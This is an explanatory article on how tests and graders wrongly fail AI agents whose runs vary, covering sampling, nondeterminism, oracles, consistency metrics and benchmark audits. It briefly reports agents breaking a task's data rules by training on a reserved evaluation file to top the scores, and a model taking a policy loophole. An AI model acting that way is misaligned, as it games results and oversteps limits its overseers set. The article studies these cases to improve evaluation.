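# False positive failures in judging stochastic AI agents

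## What it means to count acceptable variation as failure

A false positive failure is an AI agent's attempt at a task that meets every requirement but that a test or an incident rule still records as failed. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, calling tools such as a database or a payment system and acting on what they return. Given the same task twice, an agent may phrase its answer differently, take its steps in another order, or reach a different result that is just as good. Software testers formed many of their habits on programs that always return the same output for the same input. A test written the same way for an agent treats any difference from the stored answer as a defect.

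In this invented example, an online shop lets an agent decide refund requests. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* both use a similar support agent. The shop's written policy grants a full refund if an item arrived damaged and the customer asks within 30 days of delivery. The agent must confirm the customer's identity before issuing a refund, pass refunds above $100 to a human, and tell the customer how much to expect and when. A customer writes that the kettle in order A173, which cost $64 and arrived twelve days ago, has a cracked base.

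On Monday the agent confirms the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the policy, refunds $64 and writes, "We have approved your refund of $64.00. It will arrive within five working days." A developer checks that this is correct and saves it as the expected result. On Tuesday the developer sends the same request again. The agent confirms the identity, reads the policy before looking up the order, refunds $64 and writes, "Sorry about the kettle! I've sent $64 back to your card, and you should see it within five working days." An exact-match test reports a failure because the message and the sequence of calls differ from Monday's, even though the customer received the right amount and the agent followed every rule in the policy.

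Each of the two attempts is a *run* (Anthropic's word is "trial"). The full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and intermediate results, is its *trajectory*. The *outcome* is the state of the world at the end, which can differ from what the agent wrote. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A *check* is anything that judges the run, whether a script, another model or a person. A run may have several checks. Anthropic describes a refund evaluation that inspects the ticket and the refund record, requires three particular tool calls, has a model judge whether the agent showed empathy, and limits the conversation to ten turns. If all of these must pass, the evaluation will record a correct refund as a failure when the customer needs eleven turns to find the order number.

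### Why two runs of the same agent differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a support agent choosing its next action, with scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. At T = 1, the probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Halving the temperature raises the lookup to 87 percent. Doubling it lowers the lookup to 45 percent and raises the denial to 8 percent. These are toy numbers, and a real model would spell out each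 action in several tokens, but they show that the random draw that harmlessly changes the sequence of steps can also occasionally produce a denial that the policy forbids.

Testers who want repeatable runs often set the temperature to zero, which in practice means the model always takes the highest-scoring token. This removes the random draw, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the output of commercial model services still varies. This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The last digits of the scores shift, and when two tokens nearly tie, a different one can score highest. According to *The Hidden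 Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different outputs, which agreed for the first 102 tokens.

Engineers can fix this particular cause. Thinking Machines Lab published low-level routines whose result for one request does not depend on the other requests in its batch, and serving frameworks have begun to adopt them, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) lists regression suites and model-based judging among the workflows that still assume a prompt and a decoding setting determine the output.

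An agent's runs can differ even if its model always gives the same output for the same prompt. The surrounding program assembles each prompt from retrieved documents and stored memory, which may differ from one run to the next. It also applies rules for retries and timeouts, and the data its tools return can change. An order lookup may return "in transit" at noon and "delivered" an hour later. Sometimes the right answer changes too. Under a thirty-day refund policy, a request made at 23:58 on the last day qualifies, but the same request five minutes later does not. A saved answer can therefore become outdated while the agent still behaves correctly.

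Small differences also grow, because once a single token differs, the model conditions everything that follows on different text. In an agent, that text may become a different tool call, whose result shapes the next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues on which automated tests grade the agent's repair. They ran three open-weight models ten times each under several configurations and collected 60,000 trajectories. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1 percent of the trajectory. For one model, the median first difference came at token 5 at its usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero, so lowering the temperature delayed the divergence only briefly. Scores also varied at temperature zero, where one configuration solved between 19.8 and 25.2 percent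 of the issues, depending on the run. Those models are well behind the best of late 2026 and the tasks were all programming, so the spread may not be the same for a refund agent on a current model, but the mechanism applies to any agent that writes token by token and acts on what it has written.

The variation can still be reproduced in principle. Hydari and Iqbal publish a script in which two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, sample from the same random seed on an ordinary processor and should produce identical text. Such replays help a developer find where two runs diverged. They don't show whether either run was good, because an agent that wrongly refused every request about a cracked kettle in the same words would also be repeatable.

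### What counts as a failure in software

Engineers defined failure long before language models, and their definition does not mention repeatability. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a widely used reference from 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a service failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what people intend the system to do. They distinguish a failure from an *error*, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and from a *fault*, which is the cause of an error. Many errors never affect the delivered service. If the refund agent looks up order A137 by mistake, gets a toaster, and then looks up the correct order, A173, its trajectory contains an error that the customer never sees.

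Under their definition, a service can also fail because the specification "did not adequately describe the system function." A stored answer has even less authority than a specification. The refund agent's specification is the policy, and Monday's transcript is one example of following it.

One expected output came to stand for "correct" mostly because, for much software, only one output is correct. If a program squares numbers and the input is 7, a test that compares the output with 49 never passes a wrong answer or fails a right one. Such tests are easy to write and quick to run, and testers learned the trade on them. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, a teacher of the subject recalls learning that a tester decides whether a program has passed by comparing its result with an expected one. The *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing*, from ISTQB, the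 body that certifies software testers, defines "fail" and "failure" differently. A test result is a "fail" when the actual result does not match the expected one, while a "failure" is an event in which a system does not perform a required function within specified limits. The two coincide for the squaring program, but Tuesday's refund run performed its required function and still counts as a "fail".

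Testers call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behavior a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. They formally define an oracle as a rule that accepts or rejects a sequence of stimuli and responses, and the definition allows more than one right response. An oracle may accept the same events in several orders, as it should for the refund agent's two lookups. They also count database contents and configuration among the stimuli, so "the same input" means the same request in the same state of the world. Where no written rule suffices, they observe, the last resort is a person who knows the domain's informal expectations and norms.

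Agents make the problem harder because the set of good responses is large and nobody can list it in advance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same query may get different and equally acceptable responses. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) writes the inherited habit of checking for one exact output as `assert f(x) == y`, and proposes checking instead whether the agent's output has a required property often enough.

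Both works compare agent tests with *flaky tests*, which can pass on one run and fail on another with no change to the code. Bhardwaj cites research that attributes 2 to 16 percent of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. Developers usually regard a flaky test as a nuisance in the test suite and rerun it until it passes. Agent tests show the same symptom, but rerunning them until they pass is a poor remedy, because the agent's behavior may really have changed between the two runs, and the second verdict does not invalidate the first.

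### The error defined

Here x stands for a task together with the state of the world when the run begins. The acceptable set A(x) contains all the trajectories and outcomes that satisfy the requirement, meaning what the people responsible for the agent need to be true. C(x) is the set of runs that the check passes. A *false failure* is a run in A(x) but not in C(x), and a *missed failure* is a run in C(x) but not in A(x).

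| | Run meets the requirement (in A) | Run breaks the requirement (not in A) |
|---|---|---|
| **Check records a pass (in C)** | correct pass | missed failure |
| **Check records a failure (not in C)** | false failure | correctly recorded failure |

Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. They call a real oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is right, which rules out missed failures, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, which rules out false failures. They write that, in general, no oracle is both. The exact-match test on the refund agent is sound but almost as incomplete as a test can be, because C(x) contains only the run that the developer read and approved. A check that passed every run would be complete but would catch no failures. Much of the work of writing better criteria is widening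 C(x) to include more of A(x) without including anything outside it.

Real checks bring two complications. First, when another language model does the grading, its verdict can vary, so the same run may fail once and pass the next time. Barr and colleagues allow for this with a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Second, people may disagree about A(x). Hardly anyone would defend a grader Anthropic describes, which rejected the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". But in another case, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy during a simulated customer-service task. It failed the evaluation as written, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. An airline might well disagree. Whether that run was a false failure depends on whether the requirement was to help the customer within the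 letter of the policy or to enforce what the policy meant, and somebody has to decide that before the definition can be applied.

The same event can be called a "false positive" or a "false negative", depending on what counts as a positive. If a test is seen as detecting failures, a failure report is a positive, and Tuesday's run is a false positive. Software testers generally use the terms this way. James Madison University's *Defect Testing* (2009) describes false positives as apparent defects that are not defects, and ISTQB's glossary defines a false-negative result as one that misses a defect that is present. Papers on AI benchmarks often treat the grader as detecting correct answers instead, which makes a pass the positive and Tuesday's run a false negative. "False failure" and "missed failure" each keep the same meaning under both conventions.

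People confuse two measures of how often false failures occur. The *false failure rate* is the share of acceptable runs that the check records as failures. The *false share of failures* is the share of recorded failures that are false. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests and 900 of its runs are acceptable. The check wrongly fails 90 of those and correctly fails 80 of the other 100. The false failure rate is 90 out of 900, or 10 percent. The false share of failures is 90 out of 170, or 53 percent.

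Now let the agent improve until 980 of the 1,000 runs are acceptable, and leave the check alone. It still fails 10 percent of acceptable runs, which is now 98, and still catches 80 percent of the bad ones, which is now 16. The false share of failures has risen to 98 out of 114, or 86 percent. In general, if q is the share of runs that are acceptable, f the false failure rate and m the share of unacceptable runs that the check misses,

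false share of failures = fq / (fq + (1 − m)(1 − q))

and for any f above zero the result climbs toward 1 as q does. A check that served well enough on a mediocre agent will, on a good one, produce mostly false failures, though nobody has touched it. So a figure for one measure says little about the other unless the success rate comes with it, a point to keep in mind with the numbers that auditors of benchmarks report.

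### Failures that only look false

Some recorded failures come from a *broken task*, where the fault lies in the task itself and can affect every run. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests expected it in a particular location. An agent that saved the script elsewhere had done what the task asked, so its run was a false failure, but the task needs to be rewritten as well as the verdict overturned. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that in some of its own tasks the instructions were to reach a certain score, while the grader required agents to exceed it. Other broken tasks have no solution at all. Then A(x) is empty and every recorded failure is accurate, but the failures provide no information about the agent. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a leading model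 fails all of 100 attempts at a task, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

An *infrastructure fault* can cause a real failure that doesn't reflect the agent's judgment. If the payment system goes down while the agent is refunding the kettle and no money arrives, the run has not met the requirement and the check should record a failure. It would be wrong to attribute that failure to the agent's judgment, unless the requirement also covers what the agent should do in an outage, such as telling the customer and handing the case to a human. Failures of this sort tend to cluster. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) notes that leftover files, contaminated databases and exhausted memory or rate limits can make many runs fail together, which can look like a drop in the agent's ability. The developer then has a single cause to deal with, even if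 the log shows many failures.

The mistake with the worst consequences is to take a real but rare failure for harmless variation. Suppose that in one run out of fifty the agent misreads the delivery date and refuses the customer with the kettle. The developer reruns the case, sees it pass, and logs the refusal as noise. But the refusal broke the policy, and the 49 good runs do not make it acceptable. Bjarnason and colleagues give a real example from programming. Two runs of the same model at temperature zero, working on the same issue in the web framework Django, agreed for 93 tokens and then differed by a phrase, which was harmless in itself. One run then searched a whole directory and fixed the problem. The other looked in only one file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax and made the run a real failure.

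Bhardwaj writes that a single failure "may be statistical noise". This is fair when estimating the agent's success rate, since one bad run is weak evidence that the rate has fallen, but it is no reason to reclassify the run. El Filali and Bedar treat variability itself as a signal, because an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average is good. Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", so a dependable system may sometimes fail, and each of those failures still counts as a failure. The shop's tolerance for wrong refusals is a limit on their rate over many runs. It doesn't change whether a given refusal was wrong, which depends only on that run and the policy.

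## Deciding which differences between runs matter

Monday's and Tuesday's refund runs differed in the wording of the message and in the order of two lookups, and they probably differed in cost as well. None of this broke the policy. Before anyone writes a check, somebody has to list everything that can vary between runs and ask of each item whether a requirement constrains it. A check should ignore the differences that no requirement touches. For the kettle request, the list looks like this:

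| What can vary | What the shop requires | Differences that matter | Differences to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the message | It tells the customer how much to expect and when | A missing or wrong amount or date | Tone, length, an apology |
| Choice of steps | The agent confirms the customer's identity | No identity check | A second look at the policy |
| Order of steps | The identity check comes before the refund | Refund first, identity check afterwards | Policy before order, or order before policy |
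| Tool arguments | The refund call names order A173 and $64 | Another order number or amount | Search terms, the free-text reason for the refund |
| Outcome | The customer gets a full refund | A refusal, a partial refund | None |
| Cost and time | Nothing yet | None yet | All of them, until the shop sets a limit |

The policy fixes the order of only one pair of steps, so a check should enforce that order and allow the other steps in any order. People often argue about the last row. If the agent needs forty tool calls to refund one kettle, whoever pays the bill may want to count the run as a failure. That person should propose a limit, but the run passes until the shop adopts one. Making the list also reveals unwritten requirements. The shop's policy doesn't forbid refunding the same order twice or opening another customer's record along the way, but the shop would surely object to both.

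### Where runs vary in practice

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured several of these layers separately. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, ten times per task, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same data for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. The sequences of tools in two runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, and the arguments passed to the tools scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time, so a test that required an exact match with a stored message would have failed nearly every run, whether or not the agent had done the task correctly.

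Arguments varied most when the request was vague. Their similarity was 0.52 for requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 for the clearly specified tasks.

Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign, because it did not predict whether runs were correct (the correlation was 0.12). That holds only for arguments that no requirement constrains. The study's grading rubric already checked the important arguments, such as whether an email went to Alice's address, and left the rest free. In a refund call, the stated reason can vary as long as the amount is right, and an average over all arguments would hide one wrong amount among several harmless differences. The opposite mistake is to count harmless differences as failures. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a benchmark, MultiCAT-Bench, that accepts a tool call only if every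 tool and every parameter matches the stored answer. Under that rule, an agent that gave the refund reason as "cracked base" would fail if the stored call gave "damaged on arrival".

Cost can vary a great deal between runs even when nothing has gone wrong. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that repeats of one coding task under one setting typically spread around their average by a factor of 1.34, and cites an earlier finding of differences as large as thirtyfold. Both that paper and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the spread is larger for more expensive tasks. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents worked on each task ten times from the same prompt and code, and the number of files they opened varied even more than the number of tokens they used. A cost limit set close to the average would therefore fail many ordinary runs.

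Outcomes also vary between runs, and an average score can hide this. In one case from *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions that agents answer using a scientific simulator, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 5.5 percentage points between reruns, but the answers to 59 percent of the questions switched between right and wrong.

### When every run passes and the set fails

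*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. If the policy requires the refund, as it does for the cracked kettle, the two denials are failures, and checking each run separately can catch them.

Runs are harder to judge when the policy leaves room for discretion. Suppose the shop also lets the agent decide whether to grant a goodwill refund to customers who write between 31 and 45 days after delivery. A customer with a cracked kettle writes on day 34, and the agent approves the refund in three of five runs and denies it in two. The policy allows both decisions, so all five runs pass. But two customers with identical claims may get different answers, which Rabanser and colleagues note can damage an organization's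 reputation and possibly create legal liability.

If the agent approves a given request with probability p, two customers who make that same request get different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 48 percent at p = 0.6 and still 9.5 percent at p = 0.95.

Judging each run separately can't reveal the problem here. Marking the two denials as failures would imply that the policy entitles these customers to a refund, which it doesn't, and marking the three approvals as failures would take away discretion the shop deliberately granted. The shop needs a second kind of requirement that applies to a list of runs r₁, …, rₙ, for example that requests with the same relevant facts end in the same decision. Every run in the list can belong to the acceptable set A(x) while the list breaks this rule. Conversely, a list can stay within the shop's limit on wrong refusals and still contain a wrong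 refusal, which is unacceptable as a single run. Since neither kind of requirement implies the other, the shop has to write down both and check each separately.

The shop might also decide that it doesn't need equal treatment for goodwill refunds, since two human clerks with the same discretion could easily disagree too. If it does want equal treatment, it can replace the discretion with a rule or send these cases to one person. Equal treatment should not be the only requirement, because denying every goodwill request would satisfy it.

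Identical requests are rare outside a test, so a rule about equal treatment mostly concerns requests that are similar in relevant ways. An agent that is consistent on repeats of one request may still treat similar requests differently. A shop that reran a single day-34 refund request and got the same answer five times would still know little about how the agent handles a refund request for a toaster on day 36. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) analyzed about 9,000 runs by six coding agents and scored how alike the runs were in the features of behavior that helped predict success. For an agent built on Llama 405B, an open-weight model, the score was 0.35 between attempts at the same task and only 0.07 across different tasks. These scores depend heavily on how behavior is represented (with the raw features, the large gap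 between open and commercial systems disappeared), and coding is very different from handling refunds.

### Whether inconsistency is itself a fault

Rabanser and colleagues treat inconsistency as a shortfall in reliability, separate from how often an agent succeeds. They take the idea from aviation and nuclear engineering, where operators expect a control system to respond the same way every time. They argue that varied behavior also causes practical problems, because users cannot tell whether a rerun will work, auditors face a different sequence of actions each time, and nobody can budget for the cost of a run.

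They measure consistency of outcome, trajectory and resources, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For outcomes,

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs of task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Three successes in five give (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

The formula counts successes, so if the check accepts both decisions on the goodwill refunds, all five runs succeed and the task scores a perfect 1, even though the customers got different answers. To detect unequal treatment, a developer would have to feed the decision itself (approve or deny) into the formula instead of success.

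For trajectories there are two formulas:

C_traj,d = 1 − average of JSD(i, j)

C_traj,s = 1 − average of lev(i, j) / max(length of i, length of j)

Both averages run over all pairs of runs i and j of the same task, and then over tasks. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two runs use each type of action in the same proportions. The Levenshtein distance, lev, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of actions into the other. For resources,

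C_res = exp(−average of σ_r / μ_r)

where σ_r and μ_r are the standard deviation and mean of a resource r, such as money, time or the number of calls, over repeated runs. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is about 0.61.

Monday's run had four actions: confirm identity, look up the order, read the policy, refund. Tuesday's run had the same four with the middle two swapped. The proportions of actions are equal, so C_traj,d = 1. The swap takes two substitutions in a sequence of four, so C_traj,s = 0.5. A third run with Monday's first and last actions swapped would also score 0.5 against Monday's, but it would break the policy by refunding before confirming identity. An agent that made this mistake every time would score 1 on both measures, so a trajectory score cannot establish whether a run was acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues count rule violations in a separate safety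 score.

They applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys had passed an earlier audit. It attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. All the models, including the newest, had modest outcome consistency. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. If true, some of the measured inconsistency would be a by-product of ability.

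They concede that varied trajectories can be desirable. An agent that can take several routes may cope better with an obstacle or find a more efficient solution, and a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. In such cases, they advise leaving trajectory consistency out of the score or using it only for diagnosis.

The rival view is that a check should judge only the outcome and any stated constraints. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that comparing runs with a reference path systematically underestimates success because it rejects valid alternatives. It recommends checking the final state and a few key checkpoints instead. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared 143,209 runs and found that agents with nearly equal success rates worked in reproducibly different ways, which shows that paths and results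 can be only loosely connected.

The constraints are essential to this view, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) shows. In its experiment, agents had to improve the code that trains a model to predict flight delays. The score was the chance that the trained model ranked a late flight above a punctual one in hidden test data. In the main part of the study, six combinations of agent and model made 52 attempts each. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on a labeled file reserved for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so a check on the outcome alone would have ranked rule-breaking runs first. Without the ten runs, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by checking every run's code against the two rules, regardless of whether it resembled the code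 of other runs.

The second view is stronger for judging a single run. The harms that Rabanser and colleagues attribute to varied trajectories are real, but the shop can state each of them as a requirement. For example, it can require that the log show the identity check before the refund, or that a run cost at most fifty cents. If the concern is predictability itself, it belongs with equal treatment among the requirements on sets of runs.

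### When unusual runs fail more often

Several studies suggest that unusual runs fail more often, so a defender of trajectory checks can still argue that a departure from the usual path is a fair sign of failure.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. They answered 82 to 87 percent of questions correctly when they used at most two sequences, and 41 to 65 percent when they used four or more. Much of this gap reflects difficulty, because hard questions cause both more varied sequences and more errors. Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between variation and errors weakened for most models and vanished for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four.

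Mehta also sorted the questions by the number of sequences and by whether the most common answer was right. The table shows counts out of 200 questions and leaves out those with exactly three sequences.

| Model | Few paths, right | Few paths, wrong | Many paths, right | Many paths, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 135 | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 123 | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 104 | 18 | 28 | 38 |
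| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 11 | 76 | 28 |

If a developer recorded a failure whenever a model took four or more paths, 76 of the 104 failures recorded for Llama (73 percent) would be false. Gemini has the lowest rate, at 42 percent. The rule would also pass every question on which a model took the same path to the same wrong answer, and for Claude and GPT-5 these outnumber the wrong answers reached by many paths. Some of the answers marked wrong were also false failures. Among those that models gave consistently on the hardest questions, Mehta judged about 30 percent to be correct answers in another form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul".

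*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) makes the most careful case for the premise. It uses public records from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks involving tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Twenty-two models attempted each task three times. In 515 of the 2,286 complete combinations of model and task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Comparing runs within one of these combinations holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty fixed.

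Lee defined a task's canonical path as the set of tools used in more than half of its successful runs, ignoring order. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of distinct tools in the run and the set combined. To avoid circularity, Lee built each model's set from the successful runs of other model families, which was possible for 488 combinations of model and task. Successful runs had an average adherence 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task (95 percent confidence interval, 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimated that a difference of this size corresponds to a 5.3-percentage-point higher chance of success. The gap was not detectable in the first half of the runs and emerged toward the end. After a call to a tool outside the set, the next call was 23 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

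Deviation predicts failure on average, but weakly. In about 40 percent of the combinations, the successful runs were no closer to the canonical path than the failed ones. Lee also considers a monitor that flags the third of runs with the lowest adherence three quarters of the way through. The flagged runs succeeded 44.9 percent of the time, so a check that recorded them as failures would be wrong almost half the time. The success rate over all runs in the mixed combinations works out at about 49 percent, only slightly higher. In combinations where the model always succeeds, every flagged run would be a false failure. Runs in those combinations had an average adherence of only 0.665, so good runs commonly stray from the canonical set.

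The direction of causation is also uncertain. Lee argues that deviating from the path causes failure, but the data would look much the same if the agent first ran into trouble and then tried other tools to recover. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved feature of the run could cause both the deviation and the failure, and proposes an experiment to settle the question.

A canonical path also records what is common rather than what is acceptable. If most successful runs fetch a document through a search and a few use a direct connection, those few are off the path by definition, and Lee notes that the method works poorly where a task has several separate solutions. The method also ignores arguments and order, so a refund run that used all the usual tools but sent $640 would adhere perfectly. Once a check has covered the refund record and the order of the two constrained steps, adherence adds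 nothing to the verdict. It can still help a developer choose which runs to read first, or trigger a restart during a run. Lee estimates that restarting the flagged runs would raise their success rate to 53.7 percent, though nobody had tried it.

### Unclear instructions or unstable plans

Outcomes may differ between runs because the instruction is ambiguous. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of inconsistent results on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer: randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions, and plans that change from run to run. The researchers measured the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts, known as pass^3.

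Removing randomness had mixed effects. With temperature zero and a server set up to give the same result regardless of what else it was processing, two of the three smaller models tested improved, one from 12.5 to 18.0 percent and the other from 15.2 to 20.5 percent. The third fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent.

They then rewrote the instructions to state what the evaluation script checked, and tried this on stronger models. Finally, keeping the clearer instructions, they gave each agent a plan drawn from its earlier attempts and refined the plan once.

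| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Clarified, with refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 42.4% |

Clarifying the instructions helped every model, while the plans helped two and did nothing for Claude. The gain from clarification is relevant to false failures because, according to the study, the original instructions allowed several reasonable readings and the script often accepted only one. An agent that chose another reading did what the user had asked and still got a failure. The study doesn't count these failures. Clearer instructions also prevent some real mistakes, so GPT-5's 12-point gain is at best an upper limit on how many of its runs were wrongly failed in this way. A developer who sees two runs end differently should check whether the instruction permitted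 both endings before blaming the agent. For example, if a customer writes "please sort out my kettle", a refund and a replacement may both be good answers.

### Who decides

The people responsible for the agent have to decide what it must do, and they may disagree. Anthropic recommends checking that two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on a run. This matters because, according to the blog post *Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, if a task doesn't define success, the grader has to infer it later, and the results become unstable and hard to interpret.

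For the refund agent, the two experts might be the head of customer support and the person responsible for payments. They should separately judge the same sample of runs, which should include differences from every row of the table at the start of this section. For each run they fail, they should name the requirement it broke. If an expert wants to fail a run but can't name a requirement, either one is missing or the run is acceptable. If the experts disagree, the requirement is unclear, and the shop should rewrite it before anyone records the run as a failure.

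Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka encountered a run that experts might disagree about in this way. Their rules prohibited using the evaluation file's labels in training. One agent didn't use the labels, but it used the file's other columns to decide how much weight to give each training example. They called the case borderline and counted the run as compliant because no labels had been used in training. Another expert could argue that the rule was meant to keep the whole file out. Both readings are reasonable, and rerunning the agent would not help choose between them.

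High agreement between experts can also be misleading. Two experts who each pass 90 percent of runs at random would agree 82 percent of the time, so the runs on which they differ are more informative than the overall rate. Experts who share a habit, such as expecting the order lookup to come first, can agree on a requirement that doesn't exist. They also need to see sets of runs as well as single runs, because an expert who reads the five decisions on the day-34 kettle one at a time has no reason to object to any of them.

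## Writing a pass/fail check for a single run

Once the shop has agreed on what a good refund run must achieve, a developer has to write a check that passes or fails each run. When such a check rejects valid runs, it is usually because the developer compared every run with one good answer. The comparison may cover the wording, the steps, the final state of a database or the internals of a program, and well-known benchmarks have wrongly failed agents on each of these.

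### Exact strings and numbers

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a map and other websites. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes its three ways of checking a text answer. `exact_match` passes an answer only if it equals the stored one. `must_include` passes an answer if it contains the stored text. `fuzzy_match` uses a language model to decide whether the answer means the same as the stored one. If the stored answer is "$64.00", an agent that writes "The order came to $64.00" fails `exact_match` but passes `must_include`.

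Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, measured how often such checks reject good work. They had GPT-5.5 attempt a 165-task subset of WebArena under four settings, which differed in the number of steps allowed and in whether the agent received written guidance. Reviewers then reread every run that the automatic checks had failed. They overturned a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements, and they found 47 such runs, between 9 and 14 per setting. Common causes were correct answers in another format, successful changes to a website that the check missed, and valid results followed by an unexpected final action. Depending on the setting, the checks had failed 16 to 25 percent of the runs that counted as successes after review. (The reviewers did not reread the runs that had passed, so they could not find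 missed failures.)

The errors also distorted the comparison between step limits. For the agent without guidance, the automatic checks recorded 49 successes with a limit of 15 steps and 43 with a limit of 25, so the extra steps appeared to hurt performance. After review, the counts were 58 and 57.

Numbers cause similar trouble when a check has the wrong tolerance. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the original code and answering questions about its output. The benchmark's developers ran each task by hand three times and accepted any answer within a 95 percent prediction interval around their own results. For three results with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the standard formula gives

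x̄ ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3) ≈ x̄ ± 4.97s

where 4.30 comes from Student's t distribution. If a paper's code involves randomness, this is a generous margin. If the code returns the same number every time, s is zero, the interval shrinks to a point, and an answer that differs in a late decimal place fails. The grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…" came from this benchmark and fits the pattern.

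CORE-Bench also shows how easy it is to blame the grader for too much. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent, then 95 percent after corrections to the grading and a change of scaffold, the program that supplies a model with tools and manages its prompts. The benchmark team's own account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, separates the two effects. Replacing the team's standard scaffold with Claude Code raised the score from 42 to 78 percent under the old grading. The team then read the answers to eight tasks that the checks had failed, accepted all eight, and removed another task because its data was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95 percent, so they account for about 17 of the 53 points gained.

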